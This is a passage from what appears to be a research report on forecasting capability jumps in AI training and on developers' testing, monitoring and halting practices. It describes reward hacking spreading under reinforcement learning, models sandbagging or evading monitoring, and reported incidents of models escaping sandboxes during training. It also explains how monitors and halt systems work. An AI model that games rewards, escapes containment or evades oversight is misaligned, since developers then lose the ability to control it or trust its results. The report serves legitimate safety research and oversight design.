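Real training uses finite batches of attempts, so its results depend partly on chance. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, note that with rewards of 0 and 1, the basic algorithm's estimated gradient is exactly zero unless the batch contains a correct answer. A batch of 64 attempts contains one 47 percent of the time at $p = 0.01$, but only 6 percent of the time at $p = 0.001$. In the simulations in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics*, two behaviours earned the same reward and started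 out equally likely, yet runs ended with very different mixtures of the two, because whichever one the model happened to sample early became more likely to be sampled again.

### Plateaus that never end

A reward plateau in a real language model may not signal a coming jump. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent that its developers rewarded only for correct final answers. Its score climbed, then levelled off around step 2,000, below the score of a smaller published agent. The developers attributed the plateau partly to a lack of gradient and partly to the training having exhausted what the model could already do.

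*Why2Speak* (2026) reports an experiment that separates these explanations. The algorithm learned from differences between attempts at the same problem, but in about 15 of every 16 groups, all the attempts earned the same reward. The team cut that share to about 3 in 16 by making the attempts more varied and more numerous, which it estimates gave the model five to ten times as much usable gradient. Performance on new examples stayed in the same range, so the plateau was probably a ceiling, and a monitor that treated every plateau as a sign of a coming jump would have raised a false alarm.

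Large runs can also improve steadily. Microsoft AI (2026) designed the reinforcement learning for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 to produce "sustained log-linear climbs over many thousands of steps", in which each tenfold increase in training adds about the same amount to the score. Such steady improvement is compatible with jumps on individual problems. Suppose the initial success rates on a large set of problems are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to one in a million, and a problem with initial success rate $p_0$ takes time $1/p_0$ to learn. The model will have learned a third of the problems by time 100 and two thirds by time 10,000, which is a log-linear climb. Nobody has shown that this explains the shape of real curves, but it is a natural counterpart of the quantization model of pretraining.

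### An ability that fades before it returns

In the single-behaviour model, the success rate can only rise, but with more than two possible answers, the best one can become rarer even as the average reward improves. In Geodesic's account of the update, each answer receives a push proportional to its probability times its advantage, which is how much its reward exceeds the current average. A common, fairly good answer can therefore receive a stronger push than a rare, excellent one and gain probability at the rare answer's expense.

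Huang and colleagues proved that this can be severe. They constructed a problem on which the starting model needs at most six attempts, on average, to find the best answer. Under REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this type, the reward rises throughout, but the probability of the best answer first falls to nearly zero and recovers only after a long plateau. If the final reward must be within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum, the plateau's length grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof uses exact gradients, so sampling noise doesn't cause the plateau.

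Developers often penalise a model for drifting too far from a reference model, usually the starting model. This doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to allow near-perfect performance also allows the best answer to disappear. In a simplified setting where only the last layer learns, Huang's team showed that regularly resetting the reference to the latest version of the model does prevent it. The number of attempts and updates needed then depends on how often the starting model succeeds. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found a related loss of diversity under basic policy-gradient training, and found that a different method, Q-learning, reduced it.

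The theorem concerns a constructed worst case, and some developers already use resets. Still, it is a reason not to rely on a single test before reinforcement learning, because a model could pass through a stage where it almost never shows an ability it had at the start and will regain by the end.

### Traits that spread because they pay

Reinforcement learning can also spread behaviour that nobody meant to reward. The one-behaviour equation extends to this case. If a share $q$ of attempts have some trait, and those attempts earn $\Delta$ more reward on average than the rest, then

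$$\frac{dq}{dt} = \Delta\,q^2(1-q)^2 .$$

Geodesic gives reward hacking as an example. An honest solution works on 80 percent of tasks and a cheat works on all of them, so the rewards are 0.8 and 1. If cheating is rare enough at the start, the model learns the honest solution first and later turns sharply towards the cheat. With $\Delta = 0.2$ and cheating in one attempt in 1,000 at the start, the equation gives about 5,060 units of time until half of attempts cheat. The average reward would stay near 0.8 and then climb to 1, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement in skill.

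Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a way to measure such pressures on real models. Teun van der Weij and colleagues published it on 3 December with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. It is a formal framework for explaining why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It quantifies the training pressures responsible, so researchers can test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. The team checked it on several models and training pipelines.

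Its purpose is mainly to explain. Apollo wants to find the pressures that make misaligned traits more common so that developers can remove the cause. Such measurements could support a forecast if someone took them early in a run and the pressures stayed fairly constant. With the equation above, $q$ and $\Delta$ would be enough to calculate a date. But if a trait has not yet appeared in any attempt, there is no reward difference to measure.

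*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study whether reasoning about how to obtain reward will become dominant over simply doing things that happen to earn it. It doesn't predict when this would happen. In the model, such reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate if the training tasks are diverse enough. When its initial frequency and task diversity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between where it dominates and where it doesn't is almost a straight line. Neither this model nor Geodesic's has been tested quantitatively on a frontier run.

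### What carries over from pretraining

The basic explanation of jumps still applies, because in both kinds of training something grows at a rate that depends on its own size. Ratios of times are also still safer to apply from one run to another than fixed delays. An alarm set for when a success rate has doubled would go off about halfway to the jump under plain expected reward, and about 30 percent of the way under GRPO.

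The saddle calculations mostly don't apply to reinforcement learning, because they assume tiny initial weights and unchanging data. Reinforcement learning starts from a network already trained on trillions of tokens, and its data change with every update.

The fitted rules don't reliably cover gains from reinforcement learning either. Aoyama's formula applies to induction, and there is no equivalent for training on a model's own attempts. Du and colleagues found a link between pretraining loss and benchmark scores, but it can fail badly once reinforcement learning begins, as it did with GPT-4o and o3.

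To apply the new theory, a developer needs to know the pretrained model's starting success rate on each task, which nobody can yet derive from the loss. Mowshowitz quotes AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of OpenAI's loss. A developer can measure the rate by sampling, but if a model succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, even a rough estimate takes several hundred thousand attempts.

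The equations also assume that training rewards the capability in question. Developers don't normally reward a model for designing pathogens, so that ability would have to grow as a side effect of training on other tasks. None of the equations has a term for such transfer. Geodesic proposes studying a simpler version of the problem by training a model on one set of tasks and tracking its behaviour on another throughout the run.

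## What do developers rely on now, and what could theory add?

Developers of frontier models mostly watch the loss, extrapolate from weaker models and test for dangerous capabilities at set points. OpenAI also monitors what its models do during reinforcement learning. No developer is publicly known to use a theory of training dynamics to warn of a new capability. This is only weak evidence that none does, since OpenAI and Anthropic kept even their loss figures private until late 2026. Theory could probably help developers most in deciding when to test, because a skill that arrives suddenly can appear between two scheduled tests.

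### OpenAI's loss record

In November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's base models, which have been pretrained but not trained further. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for the evaluator METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. Each loss was measured after pretraining finished, so the data show progress between models but not the course of any single run.

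Pachocki reports log-perplexity, another name for the average loss. Raschka (2026) points out in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that it measures how well a model predicts the next token, not whether it can complete a task. 机器之心's Chinese report on the published records, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives values of 0.904 for GPT-4o, 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for a model that OpenAI had not released. These correspond to typical probabilities of 40, 47 and 48 percent for the correct token.

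Cotra and colleagues fitted the record with two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that month and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times faster. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss is between 0.68 and 0.70. Starting from the unreleased model, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four at the recent rate. At the older rate, it would take about 17 and 28 months.

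This extrapolation is rough because the steeper line covers less than a year. Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, though Mowshowitz doubts it. He also reports that OpenAI admits the held-out sample is small. Even a perfect forecast would only predict when loss reaches a given level. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes what Pachocki wrote about the range from 0.68 to 0.70: "I don't know what those capabilities will be". Pachocki added that OpenAI might not be testing for them yet.

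### Why an accurate loss forecast can miss a skill

Many different sets of skills can produce the same average loss. Suppose a model's loss falls by 0.003 nats because it has learned ten skills, each worth 0.0003 nats. If it could have learned any ten of 100 such skills, there are about 17 trillion possible sets. Fewer sets are likely in practice, because networks tend to learn common skills before rare ones, but that tendency doesn't predict the order of skills that are about equally common. Chance also affects when a model learns a skill. Baherwani and colleagues found that models trained with the same recipe learned the same skill at different steps, whereas a loss forecast based on the recipe would be identical for all of them.

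Test scores also depend on things the loss doesn't measure, such as how a model divides probability among the wrong answers. Suppose two models each give the right answer to a multiple-choice question a probability of 0.30. The first gives the wrong answers 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10, so it picks a wrong one. The second gives them 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so it picks the right one. The loss on the right answer is 1.20 nats for both models.

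Among models trained to reason, loss on ordinary web text correlates only weakly with benchmark scores. Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, ranked 18 such models by this loss and compared the ranking with their scores on six difficult benchmarks. The average rank correlation was 0.36. Some of the mismatch must come from differences in how developers trained the models after pretraining.

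Loss is a better guide to a model's general capability. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, by Ivanov, used a linear formula to predict the scores of 19 open reasoning models on the Epoch Capabilities Index from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. The formula explained 90 percent of the variance. But even general capability doesn't improve by a constant amount for a given drop in loss. According to 机器之心, METR noted that progress on the index had sped up much less than the fall in OpenAI's loss had in 2026.

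### The argument over common limits

Pachocki wants developers to agree on levels of loss that none of them will go below until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Loss suits this purpose because it summarises broad ability in one number, it doesn't saturate as benchmarks do, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It could also show that a model is likely to have new abilities before anyone has written a test for them.

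In reply, Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss record on 4 December. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool, which developers can use to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- It misses gains from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index where o3 scored 149. A limit between the two losses would have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.
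- Developers can make the loss look worse at almost no cost, for example by changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so they wouldn't notice.
- A limit on pretraining would push developers towards heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous.

For the third point, Kaplan compared four Claude models that went through post-training in the same period. Those with stronger pretraining behaved better in an automated audit, where misalignment scores fell from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. The strongest model was also the most aware that it was being tested, which could explain some of its good behaviour.

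Losses are also hard to compare between companies, because companies divide text into tokens differently. If one company's tokeniser splits a word in two and another's keeps it whole, the same total loss on that word gives the first company half the loss per token. Anthropic's figures run from 0.313 for the first Claude to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. They can't be meaningfully compared with OpenAI's, though they look far better, because the two records use different tokens. Developers could solve this by measuring every model on the same text and adjusting for the tokeniser, as Ivanov did.

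Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a reasonable third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset. They worry more about developers gaming the perplexity limit. In their extreme example, a model that never writes the letter Z has infinite loss but could still be extremely capable. They also expect developers to keep finding better training methods while a limit is in force, and so to catch up quickly if it were lifted. They still favour the proposal as part of a wider agreement.

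Ivanov estimated how much a limit could slow progress. Among open models, the capabilities index rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed base-model loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. If the same ratio held for closed models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, freezing the loss would slow progress by about half at most.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and also measure capabilities after training, whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. So the two companies disagree much more about limits than about warnings. Both treat a fall in loss as a reason to expect new abilities, but neither can predict from the loss which ones.

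### Forecasts from weaker models

Researchers forecast a particular skill by extrapolating from weaker models. This is hard when the skill emerges suddenly, because the weaker models all score no better than guessing and there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues created a trend in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) by fine-tuning weak models on the task. The skill then appeared in models that would otherwise have failed, and with more fine-tuning data it appeared in even weaker models.

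They described a model's score on the task as flat until its pretraining loss $L$ falls to a threshold $E$, after which the score rises in a straight line. The threshold depends on the number of fine-tuning examples $D$:

$$\text{score} = A\,\max\big(E(D)-L,\,0\big)+B, \qquad E(D) = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha}+C .$$

Here $B$ is the score from guessing, $A$ is the slope of the rise, and $k$, $\alpha$ and $C$ describe how the threshold moves. The team fitted all five numbers to models fine-tuned on different amounts of data. They then set $D$ to the small number of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave the loss at which a model should begin to succeed without fine-tuning.

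The team tested the method on open models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters and four benchmarks, which covered exam questions, math word problems, common sense and grammar. The best estimate of the threshold was within 0.1 nats of the true value each time. Even an error that small can matter late in a run, when the loss can take a large share of the training to fall by 0.1 nats. In some cases, the team could forecast the threshold from models trained with a quarter of the computation needed to reach it.

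Checkpoints from one run worked as well as separately trained models, so a developer could in principle apply the method during a frontier run. For a model of fixed size, computation is proportional to the number of tokens, so a fourfold range would give a long warning, from a quarter of the way through the run to the end. But larger models had already learned all four skills, so the study doesn't show how often the method would predict skills that never appear. The developer would also have to collect examples of the dangerous task and fine-tune a model on them, which would create a model that is better at the task.

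Later work has mostly focused on skills where weak models already show some progress. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (2024) used a series of small models to predict the benchmark scores of two OLMo 2 models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters. The average error was 4 percentage points across all tasks, and under 2 points on four of them. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) used a model's release date or training computation to estimate its general capability, then used that estimate to predict its score on tests of AI agents. This second method suits forecasts of the next generation of models, but does not indicate when an ability will appear within a run.

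The most promising successor is Patel and colleagues' method. They give a model an expert's written solution to a problem and record how well the model predicts each token. A model that can't yet solve the problem may still predict the right next step when given the earlier ones. The team combined ten measures, such as whether the expert's token was among the model's top five predictions, with eight ways of deciding which tokens matter most. No single combination worked best for every task, but a weighted mixture ranked the 18 reasoning models with a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss.

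These measures also follow smooth power laws during training. By extending the curves from early checkpoints, the team predicted later accuracy over an 18-fold range of computation, with about half the error of existing methods. For a model of fixed size, that range would run from about 6 percent of training to the end. Each measurement needs only one pass through the written solution, without fine-tuning the model or having it attempt the problem.

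The method needs expert solutions, which are sensitive documents when the task is dangerous. Its forecasts could also fail for a skill that improves suddenly. If recognising the right step depends on a circuit that hasn't formed yet, the curve may stay flat or follow a trend unrelated to the coming jump. Even for ordinary benchmarks, Patel's team cites a 2025 study by Lourie and others in which only a minority of fitted rules for task performance extrapolated reliably.

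### Tests at set points in a run

Developers can choose whether to forecast capabilities, but most of their safety policies include some commitment to test for them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists the timing of evaluations among the topics these policies cover, and that can include tests during training. It also lists conditions for halting development if a dangerous capability emerges before the developer has safeguards ready.

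The early policies tied testing to increases in computation. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the company's first framework, describes a commitment to test at each doubling of computation. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. In its first framework, in 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. Anthropic and Google DeepMind also planned tests every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning.

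Rules that require a test each time computation grows by a set multiple leave long gaps late in a run. If computation accumulates evenly, a doubling rule can leave the last half of the run untested, a fourfold rule the last three quarters, and a sixfold rule the last five sixths. A jump in capability just after a test could go unnoticed for trillions of tokens.

OpenAI's later rules depend on what a model can do. Under the 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the High threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. The second rule works only if someone tests the model during development. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company has built automated evaluations so that it can test more often, while experts continue to make slower and deeper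 assessments.

Companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to run lighter tests during development at points they define, for instance by training computation or elapsed time. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models that fall under the EU's AI Act and, unlike the Preparedness Framework, depends on legal thresholds for computation.

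However, computation has become a poor guide to capability. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish disclosed in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some of the most capable, used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations in training, the threshold at which California's and New York's laws on frontier models apply. Kaplan's explanation is that better algorithms now account for most of the growth in capability, so loss is a much better guide than computation to what a model can do.

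Some industry practices let developers test more often without spending much more. The Frontier Model Forum describes measuring a model's loss on scientific or technical text during training, before ordinary benchmarks become informative. Loss on virology papers, for example, is a more specific signal than loss on general text, but a model could get better at predicting the papers without getting better at guiding someone through an experiment. The Forum also says that developers may run part of a benchmark first, and the full set only if the early results come close to a level of concern.

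### Stopping a run that has gone wrong

OpenAI's published reasons for interrupting its training several times in 2026 show what kind of signal makes a developer stop. In July, a research model escaped its isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and got into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company immediately paused research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. On 7 August, it decided that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. By 18 August, it had also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold.

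OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, sets out the company's current safeguards, and a Japanese account, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), describes them in detail. The second long pause followed a smaller escape. On 20 September, a model working on a search task during training used a flaw in the network settings to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

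OpenAI has since built a central system called Control Room, which stops a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It acts on the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher's program has no way to stop. The company is trying to remove the remaining delay, which comes from stored copies of the permissions that allow a model to run.

The monitoring that would lead to such an order starts with classifiers that check the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes about 20 percent as much computation as the models being monitored.

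These systems respond to what a model is already doing, so they can limit the damage from a new capability but can't warn developers that one is coming. They also have little behavior to respond to during pretraining, when the model only predicts text and takes no actions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes an earlier check, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. A forecast of what the next stage of training might produce would be useful evidence in that documentation.

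On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on alignment and on protecting its models' weights. Like OpenAI's pauses, the delay was a precaution and did not depend on a forecast that a particular skill would appear at a particular point in a run.

### Where a theory-based warning would fit

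Howe's alarm for induction is the closest thing to a theory-based warning that researchers have tested. It relies on knowledge of how the induction circuit works, but Howe fitted its timing to experiments. The table compares it with the tools developers have now.

| Tool | Names a capability? | Lead time | False alarms | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General loss | No | Months between models, for a level of loss | Hard to define without a named capability | Very low |
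| Fine-tuned weaker models (Snell and colleagues) | Yes | Up to a fourfold range of computation | Unknown, since every skill tested did emerge | Many fine-tuning runs |
| Expert solutions (Patel and colleagues) | Yes | Up to an 18-fold range of computation | Unknown for dangerous skills | One pass per solution |
| Tests at set points | Yes | None for a sudden skill | Depends on the test | Minutes to weeks |
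| OpenAI's monitoring | No, it detects harmful actions | None | Staff check serious alerts | About 20% of the computation monitored |
| Howe's alarm | Yes, but only induction | About 15% of the training up to the jump | None in 33 blocked runs of small models, after a repair | Low per checkpoint, plus the trial runs |

Howe's alarm is the only one in the table whose false-alarm rate was measured on runs where the capability could not form. It is also the only one limited to a single skill that every large language model acquires anyway. The other forecasting methods are much easier to apply to new tasks because they need examples of the task but no knowledge of the circuits behind it.

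The clearest use for a theory-based warning is to fill the gaps between tests. Suppose a capability jumps at 9 trillion tokens in a run of 15 trillion, and a developer following a fourfold rule tests at 3.75 trillion and at the end. The developer would find out 6 trillion tokens late. If Howe's ratio for induction also held for this capability, which nobody has tested, the warning would come at about 7.6 trillion tokens, leaving 1.4 trillion to prepare. The warning would only have to prompt an extra test, so even a fairly inaccurate forecast could be useful.

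Theory could also improve the forecasts that developers already make. Patel's team extends power laws, and Snell's team chose its formula because it fitted the data. The solvable models give a reason to expect a particular curve, which depends on how many small factors are multiplied together. If researchers could work out the number of factors for a skill, they would know which curve to extend. They might also know when a change in the training recipe had made an old fit unreliable. Similarly, Howe's understanding of grokking helped to repair a monitor that had failed.

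Theory can help much less with the unknown abilities that Pachocki expects at lower losses, because a precursor alarm needs a known mechanism. Developers would still depend on the loss and on broad testing to detect those abilities. For known dangerous skills, a theory-based alarm would have to do better than measurements on expert solutions, which take little compute and need no theory. It could do better if a circuit forms well before those measurements show progress. Researchers could check this by running both methods on the same checkpoints.

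## What would checkpoint monitoring of a frontier run need?

A developer would need a known precursor of a specific capability, dozens of small training runs to calibrate the alarm, and staff who can respond within days. Measurements during the frontier run would take little compute. Howe ends the study of induction with a procedure that a laboratory could follow for any capability whose precursor it knows, but most of the steps are untried on large models.

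### Building the alarm

| Step | Publicly reported at frontier scale? |
|---|---|
| Name the capability and set an absolute test for it | Yes, though developers seldom publish scores from within a run |
| Find a precursor | No |
| Pair it with a graded score of behaviour | No |
| Log both often | Partly: some developers have begun to build live dashboards of test scores |
| Calibrate on small runs with many seeds | No |
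| Train blocked runs, including some where the precursor forms for another reason | No |
| Freeze the rule | Partly: some developers fix the method of an assessment in advance, but none has reported freezing an alarm |
| Recalibrate after any change of recipe | No |

An absolute test has a fixed pass mark. For network attacks, a developer might require success in five of ten attempts at two successive checkpoints. Howe at first dated each jump by when a run reached half of its own highest score, but that rule failed on one Pythia model because of a late outlier. It also wouldn't work in a live run, because nobody knows the highest score until the end.

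To find a precursor, researchers start with an older model that already has the capability, because they need to know when it appeared. Baherwani and colleagues used binary search to find when skills appeared. They tested a checkpoint in the middle of a run, then the middle of whichever half contained the change, and so on, which takes only about eight tests for Pythia's 154 checkpoints. The method assumes that a model never loses a skill once it has gained it. That assumption held for their tasks, but it would fail for the sudden reversals that Wen and colleagues found in OLMo 3.

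Howe paired the precursor with a behavioural score because each gave false alarms on its own. For a dangerous capability, the behavioural score has to start rising before the model can do the whole task. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers are exploring suitable tests, which use tasks of graduated difficulty or give partial credit for component skills.

Calibration is harder because it needs many small training runs in which the model acquires the skill. In *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues extended the Pythia family to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and stopped there for lack of computing power. On four of their eight benchmarks, no model did better than chance, so the 50 runs contain no jumps in those skills to learn from. Most dangerous capabilities would be even harder for models this small to acquire. Two of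 the ten runs at the largest size also had loss spikes and ended with unusual scores. If a forecaster sets the margin to the largest error in ten runs, one such outlier could widen every later forecast.

Blocked runs have to resemble the real run in everything except the missing capability. Suppose the precursor of an attack skill is a circuit that tracks the values of variables in a program. Training on ordinary code would also produce that circuit, so the blocked runs should include plenty of ordinary code but nothing about attacks. Howe also requires at least five blocked runs to set the threshold and another five to test it, after an attempt to set it with a single blocked run produced a meaningless value.

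Freezing the rule stops a developer from adjusting it to fit the result. One drawback, according to the Frontier Model Forum, is that evaluators often discover flaws in a test only while running it. When a frozen rule failed, Howe reported the failure, froze a repaired rule and tested it on new runs, but a frontier developer has no second run to test a repair on.

Recalibration matters because a threshold can fail on new runs even when the signal behind it still separates safe checkpoints from dangerous ones. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* fitted a separate monitor to each of four models, then applied it without refitting to other fine-tuning runs of the same model. The simplest version ranked each model's checkpoints from safe to dangerous almost perfectly. But with the threshold fixed, it wrongly flagged all 45 of Mistral's safe checkpoints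 and missed all 8 of Qwen's dangerous ones. Two other, more flexible versions raised fewer false alarms but still missed half of Qwen's dangerous checkpoints.

### How often to check

A precursor can cross its threshold just after a check. The developer then learns of it a full interval later, plus the time the test takes. If $\ell$ is the lead time, $s$ the interval between checks, $m$ the time to run the test and $r$ the time needed to respond, the warning comes early enough only if

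$$s + m + r < \ell .$$

The checkpoint schedule of a public model can easily fail this condition. Pythia's regular checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, or about 2.1 billion tokens, and its models acquired induction between two checkpoints, the second at twice the step of the first. In Howe's runs, the jump typically came at 1.19 times the step of the alarm. At that ratio, the alarm and the jump could both fall between those two Pythia checkpoints.

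OLMo's first checkpoint comes at about 4 billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues excluded the OLMo models from their study because they thought induction heads had probably formed by then. Howe later found that copying in the first OLMo generation passed the threshold between 8 and 12 billion tokens, so the checkpoints started early enough to capture the change. A developer who sets a checkpoint schedule in advance is just as uncertain about when a jump will come, and can't recover checkpoints that weren't saved.

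If the lead time between the alarm and the jump grows in proportion to the training so far, as Howe's ratio implies, the interval between checks can grow too. At the low end of Howe's range, the jump comes after 11 percent more training than the run had completed at the alarm. With checkpoints 2.75 percent apart, waiting for the next one would use up at most a quarter of that lead. A run from 1 billion to 15 trillion tokens would need about 355 checkpoints at that spacing. Aoyama's team saved 30 checkpoints per model, some of them a factor of two apart, which is enough for studying finished runs but too sparse for an alarm.

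The developer can also measure the precursor and the behavioural score without saving the weights. Hourly measurements would catch changes that happen between saved checkpoints. At 2 trillion tokens, a 2.75 percent gap between checkpoints is 55 billion tokens, and the reversals that Wen's team found took only about 20 billion each.

### From alarm to jump in days

A run of 15 trillion tokens in 90 days would process about 167 billion tokens a day, so an alarm at 2 trillion tokens would go off on day 12. If the jump came at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm's token count, as in Howe's small models, it would come between 2.22 and 2.72 trillion tokens, or 1.3 to 4.3 days after the alarm. Nobody has tested this range at that scale or for any capability except induction.

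| Alarm at | Day of the run | Days to the jump, shortest | Typical | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 trillion tokens | 3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 trillion | 12 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 5 trillion | 30 | 3.3 | 5.7 | 10.8 |
| 10 trillion | 60 | 6.6 | 11.4 | 21.6 |

Serious evaluations often take longer. In April 2025, the Frontier Model Forum said that automated comparisons between models take days and bottleneck assessments take up to a couple of weeks. Automation may have shortened some of this work since then. The European Union's code of practice expects outside evaluators to have at least 20 business days for most evaluations, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). In practice, the evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week.

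At the low end of Howe's range, no alarm in this run could give two weeks of warning. The longest warning would be nine days, from an alarm on day 81 for a jump on the last day.

An evaluation that ended before the jump would test a model that still lacked the capability, so the lead time is more useful for preparing than for testing. The developer can book experts, set up the test environment, tighten security and save extra checkpoints throughout the forecast window. Evaluators may also need a version of the model with fewer safety refusals, because refusals can hide what the model can do. They can then test checkpoints from after the window.

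Unless the developer pauses the run, the model will train on another 2.3 trillion tokens during a two-week assessment, so the results will be out of date when they arrive. The Frontier Model Forum says some developers are looking for automated measures to confirm that a model hasn't changed too much since the snapshot that evaluators tested, but these aren't yet reliable.

If an alarm is raised after day 66, its window extends past the end of the run. If no jump comes before the run ends, the alarm may still have correctly predicted a capability that needed more training. Howe separates these cases from false alarms. A developer should too, since training usually continues after pretraining ends.

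### Twenty alarms in one run

A developer would want to watch for more than one capability. Suppose 20 monitors each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm during a run, and their errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64 .$$

The average is one false alarm per run, whether or not the errors are independent. If the errors were correlated, monitors would go off together more often, so more runs would have no false alarm and others would have several at once.

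To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor's false alarm rate is below 5 percent, a developer needs 59 blocked runs without a false alarm. Howe's 33 blocked runs are compatible with a rate of almost 9 percent, and 20 monitors at that rate would give at least one false alarm in about 85 percent of runs. To keep the chance of any false alarm among the 20 at 5 percent per run, each monitor would need a rate of about 0.26 percent, and showing that would take nearly 1,200 blocked runs per monitor.

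Confirming each alarm with a second test costs much less. If the second test wrongly confirms 5 percent of false alarms, each monitor's false-alarm rate falls to 0.25 percent, and the chance of a false alarm anywhere in the set falls to about 5 percent. The second test must use different evidence, such as the model's predictions on expert solutions, because two measurements of the same circuit would tend to be wrong in the same cases. Requiring both tests to agree also means missing more real jumps. If each test catches 90 percent of them, both together catch only 81 percent. It makes sense to act on one signal when the response is inexpensive and to wait for two when it is expensive.

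### Who acts on a weak signal

How much an alarm should worry a developer depends on how likely the capability was beforehand. Suppose the chance was 1 percent, and the alarm goes off in 90 percent of runs with a real jump and 5 percent of runs without one. After an alarm, the chance that the capability is coming is about 15 percent. That justifies a day of extra tests but probably not a halt. If an independent test with the same error rates is also positive, the chance rises to 77 percent, and stronger measures become reasonable.

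Staff on duty should be able to order extra tests and more frequent checkpoints without asking anyone. After a second signal, a senior person responsible for safety could restrict access to the weights and start a full assessment. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that once tests confirm a dangerous capability, developers strengthen security for the rest of training and add technical safeguards before anyone in the company uses the model. An unexpectedly low score also deserves a closer look, because the test may be faulty or the model may be underperforming on purpose.

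Someone with the authority to weigh safety against commercial priorities should decide whether to halt the run. The Forum recommends that this person be separate from the team that runs the tests and accept formal responsibility for the remaining risk. The alarm comes one to four days before the jump, so a company that only starts discussing its options then may well be too late. It has to agree beforehand on who is allowed to take which action in response to each signal.

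The signal also has to reach those people in time. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) propose that outside evaluators check whether warnings during training reach human reviewers soon enough to affect the run. They note that Anthropic hasn't extensively evaluated the human-review stage of its existing monitoring, which looks for harmful behaviour. They recommend taking serious or unresolved concerns first to the company's board or another oversight body, and to a government body if that fails.

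If a developer keeps changing the data until the alarm stops, the model might still gain the capability, but without the usual precursor. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) similarly argues that a developer who repeatedly alters training to remove signs of bad behaviour is in effect optimising against those signs, even if each change is reasonable.

### What outside assessors would need to see

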